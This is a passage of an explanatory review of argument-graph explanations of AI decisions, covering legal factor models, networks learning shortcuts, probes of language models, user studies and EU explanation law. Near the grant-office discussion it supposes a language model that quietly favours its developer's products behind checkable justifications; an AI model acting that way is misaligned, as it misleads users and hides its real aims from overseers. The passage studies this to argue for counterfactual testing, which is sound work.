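For images, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2024) add a layer between the part of the network that detects patterns and the part that chooses the class. The layer's units correspond to characteristic patches of images, so the arguments start from something a person can look at. The network has to be designed with this layer, so the method can't explain a network that somebody else has already trained.

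No comparable translation seems to exist yet for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One obstacle is size. The largest network in Kim and Lee's experiments has fewer than five million weights, while even the small language models in most faithfulness studies have billions. Another obstacle is attention, because a transformer recalculates for each text how much one word should draw on another, whereas the weight between two neurons in a multilayer perceptron is fixed after training and can become a fixed support or attack. Transformers also use normalisation and skip connections, which carry values past a layer, and Kim and Lee leave open how to handle both.

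An attention pattern can be drawn as a graph, but each support edge would need to be tested by intervening on the attention heads (separate attention units within a layer). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how early researchers found heads that linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and took the patterns as explanations. Critics then showed that attention doesn't reliably reveal what mattered to the output, and researchers began intervening on the heads to find out what did.

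### Starting from a hand-built graph

Potyka's translation also works in reverse, which may be its most practical use. An expert could draw a small graph with named arguments, convert each base score into a bias and each edge into a connection, and train the resulting network on past cases. A base score of 0.8, for example, becomes a bias of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The trained network would be small, its graph would represent it exactly, and each node would start with the meaning the expert gave it.

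Potyka proposes this without testing it, and training could undo some of the expert's work. A weight can change sign, which turns a support into an attack, though this would be visible in the graph. It would be harder to notice if a node labelled "income exceeds the limit" came to track something else. This could happen if the node receives the applicant's postcode as well as their income and the training data contain only final decisions, because training would then not require the node's activation to match its label.

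## Do systems trained on legal decisions learn the reasons experts wrote down?

Potyka's idea of training an expert's graph on past cases would work only if training preserved the expert's reasons. Law is a good field for testing this because lawyers and computer scientists have spent decades writing down, in a form a program can run, which facts favor each side. Researchers can train a system on outcomes alone and compare what it learned with those written reasons. In the clearest experiments, neural networks predicted about 99% of outcomes correctly while making little use of one or two of the rules that determined those outcomes.

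These written models take experts a lot of work to build. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with recent systems that predict outcomes directly from the text of a case. Those systems need much less expert work, but they don't use explicit legal reasoning that a lawyer could check.

### Twenty-six factors

The best-known written model comes from CATO, a program from the 1990s that taught law students to argue from precedents. It covers American trade-secret law, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential business information. CATO describes each dispute with 26 legal factors, typical patterns of facts that favour one side. Their numbers run to F27 because there is no F9. Six of them are:

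| Factor | Favours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F6 | Plaintiff | The plaintiff took security measures |
| F15 | Plaintiff | Only the plaintiff made the product |
| F16 | Defendant | Reverse engineering could reveal the information |
| F19 | Defendant | The plaintiff took no security measures |
| F25 | Defendant | The defendant did reverse-engineer the information |
| F27 | Defendant | The plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum |

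*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on this kind of reasoning, defines a case as only the set of factors present and the party that won. CATO also arranges the factors in a hand-built graph. For example, F6 supports the more abstract statement that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and F19 attacks it.

Someone has to read each judgment and decide which factors it contains. Researchers analysed 148 cases this way for CATO and another 38 for a later program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), which connects CATO's factors to the legal issues a court must decide.

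### From factors to a verdict

CATO's graph doesn't settle what follows when some factors support a statement and others attack it. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases*, solve this by giving each statement *acceptance conditions*, a list of tests that a program tries in order until one applies. Their method is called ANGELIC. For the statement that the information was already known, the tests are:

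1. Accept it if competitors knew the information (F20).
2. Accept it if the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum (F27) and was not the only maker of the product (F15).
3. Accept it if the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum and had not kept it secret from outsiders.
4. Otherwise, reject it.

The program works upwards from the factors until it reaches a verdict. It needs no base scores, because the order of the tests determines which reason takes precedence.

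The first version decided 25 of 32 real cases correctly. It was right in all ten cases that defendants won but wrong in seven of the 22 that plaintiffs won. Five of those seven involved F16. In the graph, the mere possibility of reverse engineering was enough to defeat the plaintiff, but the courts had not treated it that way. Another mistake was *Goldberg v. Medtronic*, where the plaintiff had disclosed the information publicly. The court held that Medtronic could not escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful sources it had not used.

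So even an expert's graph is a theory of how courts decide, and it can be wrong or go out of date. In a second area, police searches of vehicles, the program decided nine of ten cases correctly. Its only error was on the most recent case, in which the Supreme Court had rejected the earlier rule.

A system can also predict well without the experts' structure. In an earlier comparison that Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues report, CATO predicted 77.8% of trade-secret cases correctly and IBP 91.4%. Naive Bayes, a statistical method that learns how often each factor accompanies each outcome, reached 86.5% without any graph. We therefore can't tell from accuracy on real cases whether a system has learned the experts' reasons.

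Practical use requires still more work. In *ANGELIC II*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) record a source for every acceptance condition, so that a lawyer can find the parts to revise when the law changes. The sources include statutes, leading cases and official guidance. The guidance on one part of a single article of the European Convention on Human Rights runs to 130 pages. They also write questions that help users decide which factors a case contains. *Noise induced hearing loss* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) describes an ANGELIC application built with staff at Weightmans, a British law firm, for just one type of injury claim.

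### Training a network on known rules

With real judgments, nobody can be certain which reasons produced the outcome. Trevor Bench-Capon avoided this problem in 1993 by inventing both the law and the cases. In his fictional scheme, pensioners can claim the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital if they meet six conditions:

- They are at least 60 (women) or 65 (men).
- They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
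- They are the patient's spouse.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
- They live less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying in hospital, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated applicants and labelled each one by these rules. Bench-Capon then trained small neural networks on the labelled applicants without giving them the rules. The networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance.

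*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. Each applicant had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. The researchers trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, and repeated the whole process 50 times.

They used two kinds of data, each with equal numbers of eligible and ineligible applicants. In the first, which I will call mixed cases, ineligible applicants could fail several conditions at once.

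 In the second, single-failure cases, every ineligible applicant failed exactly one. To test a single condition, the researchers also generated applicants who met all the others, so that only that condition could decide the outcome. The table gives the accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Mixed cases | Single-failure cases | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
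| 2,400 mixed cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 mixed cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | about 96% | about 91% | about 86% | about 86% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half the applicants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that ignored distance and approved everyone would score 50%. The networks in the first row did almost exactly that, even though they were right on 99% of mixed cases.

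They could do this because ineligible applicants in Bench-Capon's mixed cases failed about four conditions on average. A network that failed to detect a wrong distance would usually still reject the applicant for failing another condition. Bench-Capon calculated that checking only four of the six conditions would classify 98.95% of the cases correctly.

Single-failure cases remove this shortcut. Training on even 2,400 of them raised accuracy on the age and distance tests by more than 30 percentage points. The systems learned these two conditions better from those 2,400 cases than from 50,000 mixed ones.

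A network could still be highly accurate after learning a rule badly. In 1993, the networks trained on single-failure cases began approving women at about 45 and men at about 50, roughly 15 years too early. In the replication, networks trained on 50,000 such cases began approving applicants at the correct ages. When Steging and colleagues reduced the law to the age and distance conditions, networks learned both almost perfectly from either kind of data. The conditions were therefore not too hard to learn, but networks trained on the mixed cases under the full law could be accurate without learning them.

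### A real law with a missing condition

Steging and colleagues also tested networks on Dutch tort law, which determines when somebody must pay for damage they caused. They described each case with ten yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 possible cases, of which 112 create a duty to pay. Networks trained on examples of every possible case learned the law almost perfectly.

Other networks were trained on 500 cases that covered about 35% of the possibilities. They were still right 98% to 99% of the time on ordinary test cases, but they did badly on imputability, the requirement that the law can hold the person responsible for the act. They scored 91% to 94% on the test for this condition, but a network that ignored the condition would have scored 87.5%, because that share of the test cases met it.

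The researchers report that the networks wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases that failed the condition. This doesn't quite match the accuracy figures, which imply mistakes in at most about half to three-quarters of those cases. Either way, the networks had largely failed to learn the condition.

The training data probably explain why. Only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty to pay fail on imputability alone. The smaller training set contained 250 of the 912, so on average it would have included only four or five of those 16.

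### How far do these results carry over?

Steging and colleagues turn their experiment into a general method. Developers check that a system is accurate, have experts design test cases for particular conditions, and then compare the system's answers with the correct ones. This is a counterfactual test in which the law determines the correct answer, and it works on any system that accepts new cases.

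However, the method tests only the conditions that experts think of. If the grant system used postcodes, a test of the income rule might show that the system ignored income, but not that it used postcodes instead. The method also doesn't specify how to build the test cases, which is much harder for a long judgment than for a row of numbers.

According to Steging and colleagues, studies from 2005 and 2009 applied other learning techniques to the welfare problem and also failed to recover all six conditions. But Steging and colleagues used artificial cases whose labels always followed the rules. Real cases contain disputed facts and occasional bad decisions, and a language model has already learned a good deal about law before it is trained on outcomes. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how such a model would perform. The underlying problem should still apply, because no system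 can learn from outcomes alone that a condition matters if other conditions nearly always give the same answer.

### Graphs built from past cases

Another approach builds the argument graph from the cases themselves. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) study one such method, abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*. Each past case becomes an argument for its outcome, and the graph also contains a default outcome that stands unless a case defeats it.

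A past case attacks another if it has the opposite outcome and includes all of the other's factors plus at least one more. If a third case has the attacker's outcome and its set of factors falls between theirs, only that closer case attacks. The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new case lacks, which removes irrelevant precedents. The program then accepts every argument that has no attackers, along with those that the accepted arguments defend. If the default is among them, the new case gets the default outcome. Otherwise, it gets the opposite outcome.

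Suppose the default is "not guilty" and a court has convicted one defendant of homicide. The conviction attacks the default, so the program would output "guilty" for a new defendant who killed in self-defence. If the court acquits that defendant instead, the acquittal enters the graph and attacks the earlier conviction. In the next case of homicide in self-defence, the acquittal defeats the conviction, so the default stands and the program outputs "not guilty".

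This graph explains the program's decision exactly, but it can still miss the legal reason. If the acquitted defendant's case had also listed having no previous convictions as a factor, the program would treat the acquittal as irrelevant to a defendant who killed in self-defence but had a criminal record, and would convict. One acquittal isn't enough to identify which of the two factors mattered. An expert would build that knowledge into the graph from the start.

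Paulino-Passos and Toni also applied the method to 32 trade-secret cases and found that the order of decisions could change the predicted outcome. The program predicted that the plaintiff would win one new dispute and lose a second, which was the same except for an additional factor favoring the defendant. Once the first prediction was in the graph as a decided case, the program predicted that the plaintiff would win the second as well, although the first case had introduced no new legal reason. A lawyer could exploit this by bringing the cases in the right order. The researchers' revised version prevents this by adding a case only if the existing graph would have decided it differently.

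### Letting language models read the precedents

AA-CBR normally requires people to list the factors in every past case. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) use language models for this job. For each past case, a model reads the description and decides whether the new case's factors cover it. If they do, the model lists the factors the two cases share. A program then builds the graph and computes the outcome.

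The researchers tested this on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors, such as insufficient income or a long employment history. They compared the results with the outcomes that AA-CBR gives when it has the correct factors. The alternative was to put all the cases into one prompt and ask for the answer. These are the results for GPT-4o, first with rejection as the default outcome and then with approval:

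| Factors in the new case | Single prompt | Graph method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% / 60% | 24% / 46% |
| 8 | 46% / 62% | 74% / 66% |
| 10 | 18% / 80% | 98% / 96% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning becomes more important as cases contain more factors. But the models' tendency to call past cases relevant when they weren't could explain their results at least as well. This bias causes many errors when the new case has six factors, because only about 6% of past cases are relevant, but none when it has all ten, because every past case is then relevant.

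The graph method's low scores are also worse than they look, because a program that always gave the default outcome would have been right at least half the time. With six factors, a test set of ten past cases has no relevant precedent about half the time, and the default is then correct. The graph still determined each decision, but it often contained precedents that should not have been there.

### Are the factors inside language models?

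A language model might represent the experts' factors internally without being trained to use them. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 CATO factors in three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. They used language models to write and label 6,992 short passages that each expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217.

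The researchers trained a probe for each factor on the models' activations and tested it on new passages. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a passage with the factor above one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. The probe for every factor scored at least 0.998 in every model.

However, a classifier that counted only words and pairs of words also came close to a perfect score. In several passages about missing security measures, the company keeps its files "on a shared drive with no access controls", so recognising a few phrases may be enough to identify them. The result shows that the activations contain information that identifies the passages, but not that the models represent the legal concept separately from its usual wording.

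Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The single best feature for each factor had an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00. Five selected features did nearly as well as the full activations, while five random ones did little better than guessing.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best predictor of both F16 (somebody could reverse-engineer the product) and F25 (the defendant did reverse-engineer it). These factors are legally different. In the ANGELIC graph, F16 bears on whether the information was available elsewhere, and F25 on whether the defendant obtained it by questionable means. A model that relied on this feature alone might confuse the two issues.

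The experiment can't show whether that happens, because the models did not decide any disputes. Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing or strengthening individual features and checking whether a model's output changes. They also suggest testing models on passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. This test should distinguish a model that has learned the factor from one that only counts words.

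### Models that find factors and graphs that decide

Hybrid systems don't have to learn the law's structure from data. SMILE+IBP, a 2009 system that Santosh and colleagues describe as pioneering, uses a text classifier to identify the factors in a case and IBP's hand-built model to predict the outcome from them. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon take a similar approach in *Reasoning with Legal Cases: A Hybrid ADF-ML Approach*. ADF stands for abstract dialectical framework, the kind of graph with acceptance conditions that ANGELIC draws on.

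The hand-built part can't skip a condition as Steging and colleagues' networks did, because the program applies every test the experts wrote. But the classifier can still learn a shortcut for an individual factor. If most plaintiffs with good security in the training cases were large companies, it might find F6 whenever the plaintiff is large. The graph would then give security measures as the reason for a decision that depended on the company's size.

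Identifying factors is also difficult for people. In *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a supplier made aircraft windows to Boeing's design and went on selling them as spare parts after its contract ended. Atkinson and Bench-Capon ask whether giving the design to a supplier counts as disclosing a secret to outsiders (F10). They suggest that a user might reasonably compare the supplier to a subcontractor and decide that F10 doesn't apply. But Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues use a description of the case that includes F10. A classifier trained on one reading would score lower when tested against the other, even if it got the facts right.

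## Can a justification be useful without being faithful?

A justification that leaves out the real cause of a decision can still be useful if readers can check every premise and need to know only whether the conclusion is right. In one experiment, argument graphs helped people reject wrong answers to word puzzles, although none of the graphs recorded how a model had reached an answer. Such a justification is much less useful to someone who needs to predict how the system will treat the next case. EU data protection law also gives people a right to know what an automated system actually did with their data.

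A justification can be sound even if it doesn't describe how someone reached the conclusion. A mathematician might guess a theorem from a rough drawing and prove it a year later, and leaving out the drawing doesn't weaken the proof. Likewise, if the applicant's income in the grant case exceeds the limit, the letter gives a sound justification under the office's rules, even though the system refused the grant because of the postcode.

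### The case for judging AI by its arguments

Cakar and Kristensson, whose program for extracting graphs did well on student essays, think a justification is what we should demand from AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can observe the neural processes behind a person's reasoning.
2. Society manages anyway, by judging people on whether they can give arguments and evidence that others can check.
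3. The workings of large AI models are hidden too, and full explanations of them get further out of reach as the models become more complex.
4. We should therefore hold AI to checkable arguments, not to "mechanistic transparency", an account of the computation inside the model.

They add that models write far too much for people to check by hand, so a program has to help. Theirs adds a list of known facts to the extracted graph and flags any statement that a fact attacks. It treats human and machine writing alike. In a demonstration, a team of AI agents wrote a risk assessment, and the program found contradictions between the report and the listed facts. But the researchers had chosen those facts to contradict statements they had picked by hand, so the demonstration doesn't show how many errors the program would miss in practice.

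Psychologists have plenty of evidence about human reasoning, although Cakar and Kristensson give none. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with common ideas about what usually causes such choices, not by observing their own thinking. Mayne and colleagues found something similar in language models, whose explanations predicted their behaviour only slightly better than another model's explanations did.

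The stockings study supports the claim that human reasoning is hidden, but it also weakens the rest of the argument. Psychologists discovered the effect of position by running an experiment, and checking the shoppers' arguments would not have revealed it.

People check for bias as well as weighing arguments, because a biased person can often find a respectable argument. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, however well they could argue for their rulings. Discrimination investigators compare how an employer treated similar applicants.

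The comparison with people also overlooks a way in which AI is easier to examine. Testers can easily give a program the same application a hundred times, changing only the postcode, and get a fresh decision each time, which they can't expect from a human official. This counterfactual test doesn't require any knowledge of the program's inner workings.

### Where a justification is enough, and where it fails

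Cakar and Kristensson's argument works best when readers can check every premise and only the conclusion matters. If an AI agent warns that a valve will fail under pressure and an engineer's test confirms it, it makes no difference why the agent thought of the valve. The hazards the agent left out could still matter, because checking the arguments in a report doesn't reveal missing ones.

The grant office is a harder case. In the earlier example, the system refuses 50 of 100 applicants based on their postcodes. Ten of those 50 have incomes within the limit, and ten of the applicants it approves have incomes above it. Suppose the income limit is the office's only rule and every refusal letter cites a high income.

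An inspector who checks the letters will find ten false ones, which helps those applicants. But the inspector will accept the other 40 and will have no letters to check for the ten people who wrongly received grants. None of the letters mentions postcodes, so the office may correct the ten mistakes and keep the system. The system will then refuse the next eligible applicant from the same area. An adviser who believed the letters would wrongly predict that this applicant would succeed.

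Bias of this kind has done serious harm. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe how the Dutch tax authorities used an opaque algorithm to identify possible childcare benefit fraud. The algorithm was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities penalised the families it flagged and told them to repay the money. A difference in rates appears only in a comparison of many families, so even a careful review of the reasons in one family's file could have missed it.

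A hidden aim can be even harder to find, because every decision may be defensible. Imagine a financial adviser who always recommends whichever suitable fund pays the highest commission. Each recommendation comes with a true and checkable argument, so a client who sees only one can't tell that the commission influenced the choice. Moving the highest commission to another suitable fund and checking whether the adviser then recommends that fund would expose the aim. The same kind of test would be needed to detect a language model that quietly favoured its developer's products.

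### Do argument graphs help people reject wrong advice?

People may not check an argument even when doing so could reveal a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The explanations didn't help people override wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first choice differed from the AI's switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted an AI fact-checker more were somewhat less likely to use the underlying evidence, so the people most at risk of being misled may be the least likely to check.

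Argument graphs might make checking easier. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 204 people recruited online in the United States. Of these, 107 worked on word puzzles, such as finding the order of seven objects from a set of clues, and the other 97 on picture puzzles, which required completing a pattern of shapes. Each person did 15 puzzles and saw the explanations either as graphs or as text with headings and bullet points.

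GPT-5.4 generated an argument graph for each puzzle, and the researchers produced both explanation formats from it so that the content was the same. The graphs had short labels, different colours for support and objection, and branches that participants could open or close. Participants answered each puzzle, read the explanation, and then gave a final answer. For five of the 15 puzzles, the explanation supported a wrong answer.

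The model received each puzzle together with the answer it had to argue for. The graphs were therefore justifications only, and could not have been faithful to the way a model solved the puzzle. The table shows how the results with graphs differed from those with text, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Word puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | −14.4 | Not significant |
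| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right answer | Not significant | +18.6 |
| Accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one | Not significant | −16.5 |

The graphs helped people reject wrong advice on hard word puzzles, reducing how often they followed wrong answers by 19.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found no such benefit on easy puzzles, but this is weak evidence because each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong explanation.

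Word puzzles suit this kind of checking because they include every fact the reader needs. Wang and colleagues examined 60 graphs that argued for wrong answers and found that half contained a faulty inference and 43% contained false evidence. Graphs for right answers almost never had these faults. A careful reader could therefore find the mistake by comparing the graph with the puzzle. The 40 accurate refusal letters contain no such mistake, so diagramming them more clearly would not help anyone find the postcode rule.

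On picture puzzles, the graphs made people's decisions worse. Wang and colleagues think this is because a graph describes shapes in abstract statements that are hard to compare with the image. Many participants asked for the relevant shapes to be highlighted in the picture. The researchers also suggest that the graphs made flawed reasoning look more credible. Their figures don't clearly support this, because people with graphs rejected right answers more often but were not significantly more likely to follow wrong ones. They also spent less time on each puzzle, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7 for text, so they may simply have understood the explanations less well.

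For both kinds of puzzle, participants preferred the format that gave worse results, so a developer who relied on users' preferences would choose the worse format. On seven-point scales, people with word puzzles rated the graphs 0.76 points less satisfying than text and found them harder work. People with picture puzzles rated the graphs 0.74 points more satisfying than text, and also more engaging and helpful. Wang and colleagues do not list self-reported trust among the significant differences.

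The benefit on word puzzles appeared mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. Across both kinds of puzzle, graphs made these people less likely to follow wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones, so some of the effect may be general scepticism. Scepticism can't explain all of it, because people with graphs also found the right answer more often after a wrong explanation.

### Working with a graph

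*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets people edit the graph as well as read it. The program extracts claims, evidence and warrants from a set of documents, following Toulmin's model. A language model can propose additions to the argument, but only the user can make them.

One of their worked examples concerns the claim that adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing treatment helps patients. The graph has 16 items in favour of the claim and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from four studies on mice. In a large trial with patients, 27.7% responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% for the existing treatment alone. None of the papers states the warrant that results in mice carry over to patients, and the program marks it as inferred. The graph is useful here because it exposes a weak step, whether or not it shows how anyone came to believe the claim.

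The researchers wrote this example themselves. They also showed the program to four experts, from consultancy, product development, law and immunology, in guided sessions of about an hour. The sessions showed what the experts thought was missing. The lawyer wanted to know how recent a case was and which court had decided it, and the immunologist wanted to know whether a paper had passed peer review, but a support arrow contains none of this information. The consultant worried about losing control, because sorting through documents was also a way of learning what was in them. The sessions did not measure whether the graphs improved anyone's judgment. Vink and colleagues conclude that readers should examine a coherent graph rather than treat it as evidence that the reasoning is sound.

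### What do legal duties to explain require?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the right to contest many of those decisions. "Logic" could mean the rules that justify a result or the process that produced it, and a company that wants to hide that process would prefer the first meaning.

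The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone company had refused the contract because an automated credit assessment rated the customer too low. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

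Another Austrian court then appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the formula, and the value she had received for each factor. It also included other scores that the company had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether the account was accurate. Those scores go beyond a justification of one decision, because they would let her compare her treatment with other people's.

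The CJEU ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which requires a causal account. The grant office's letter would not meet this requirement, even if the applicant's income were above the limit. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A perfectly faithful graph of a neural network with a million edges would therefore fail too.

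The EU's AI Act is less clear. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role requires a causal account, but a justification might be enough for the main elements. An official who followed the grant system's recommendation could honestly list income as a main element without knowing about the postcode. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer group BEUC, interprets the article more strictly. It argues that the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, which the official's answer would not do.

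Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that computational argumentation is the best way to meet these duties, partly because people can challenge an argument. This is plausible when a system computes its decision from the graph, though its scores can still hide an influence on the decision. If a model writes the graph after the decision, the applicant can challenge the graph, but may win the argument about income and still be refused because of their postcode.
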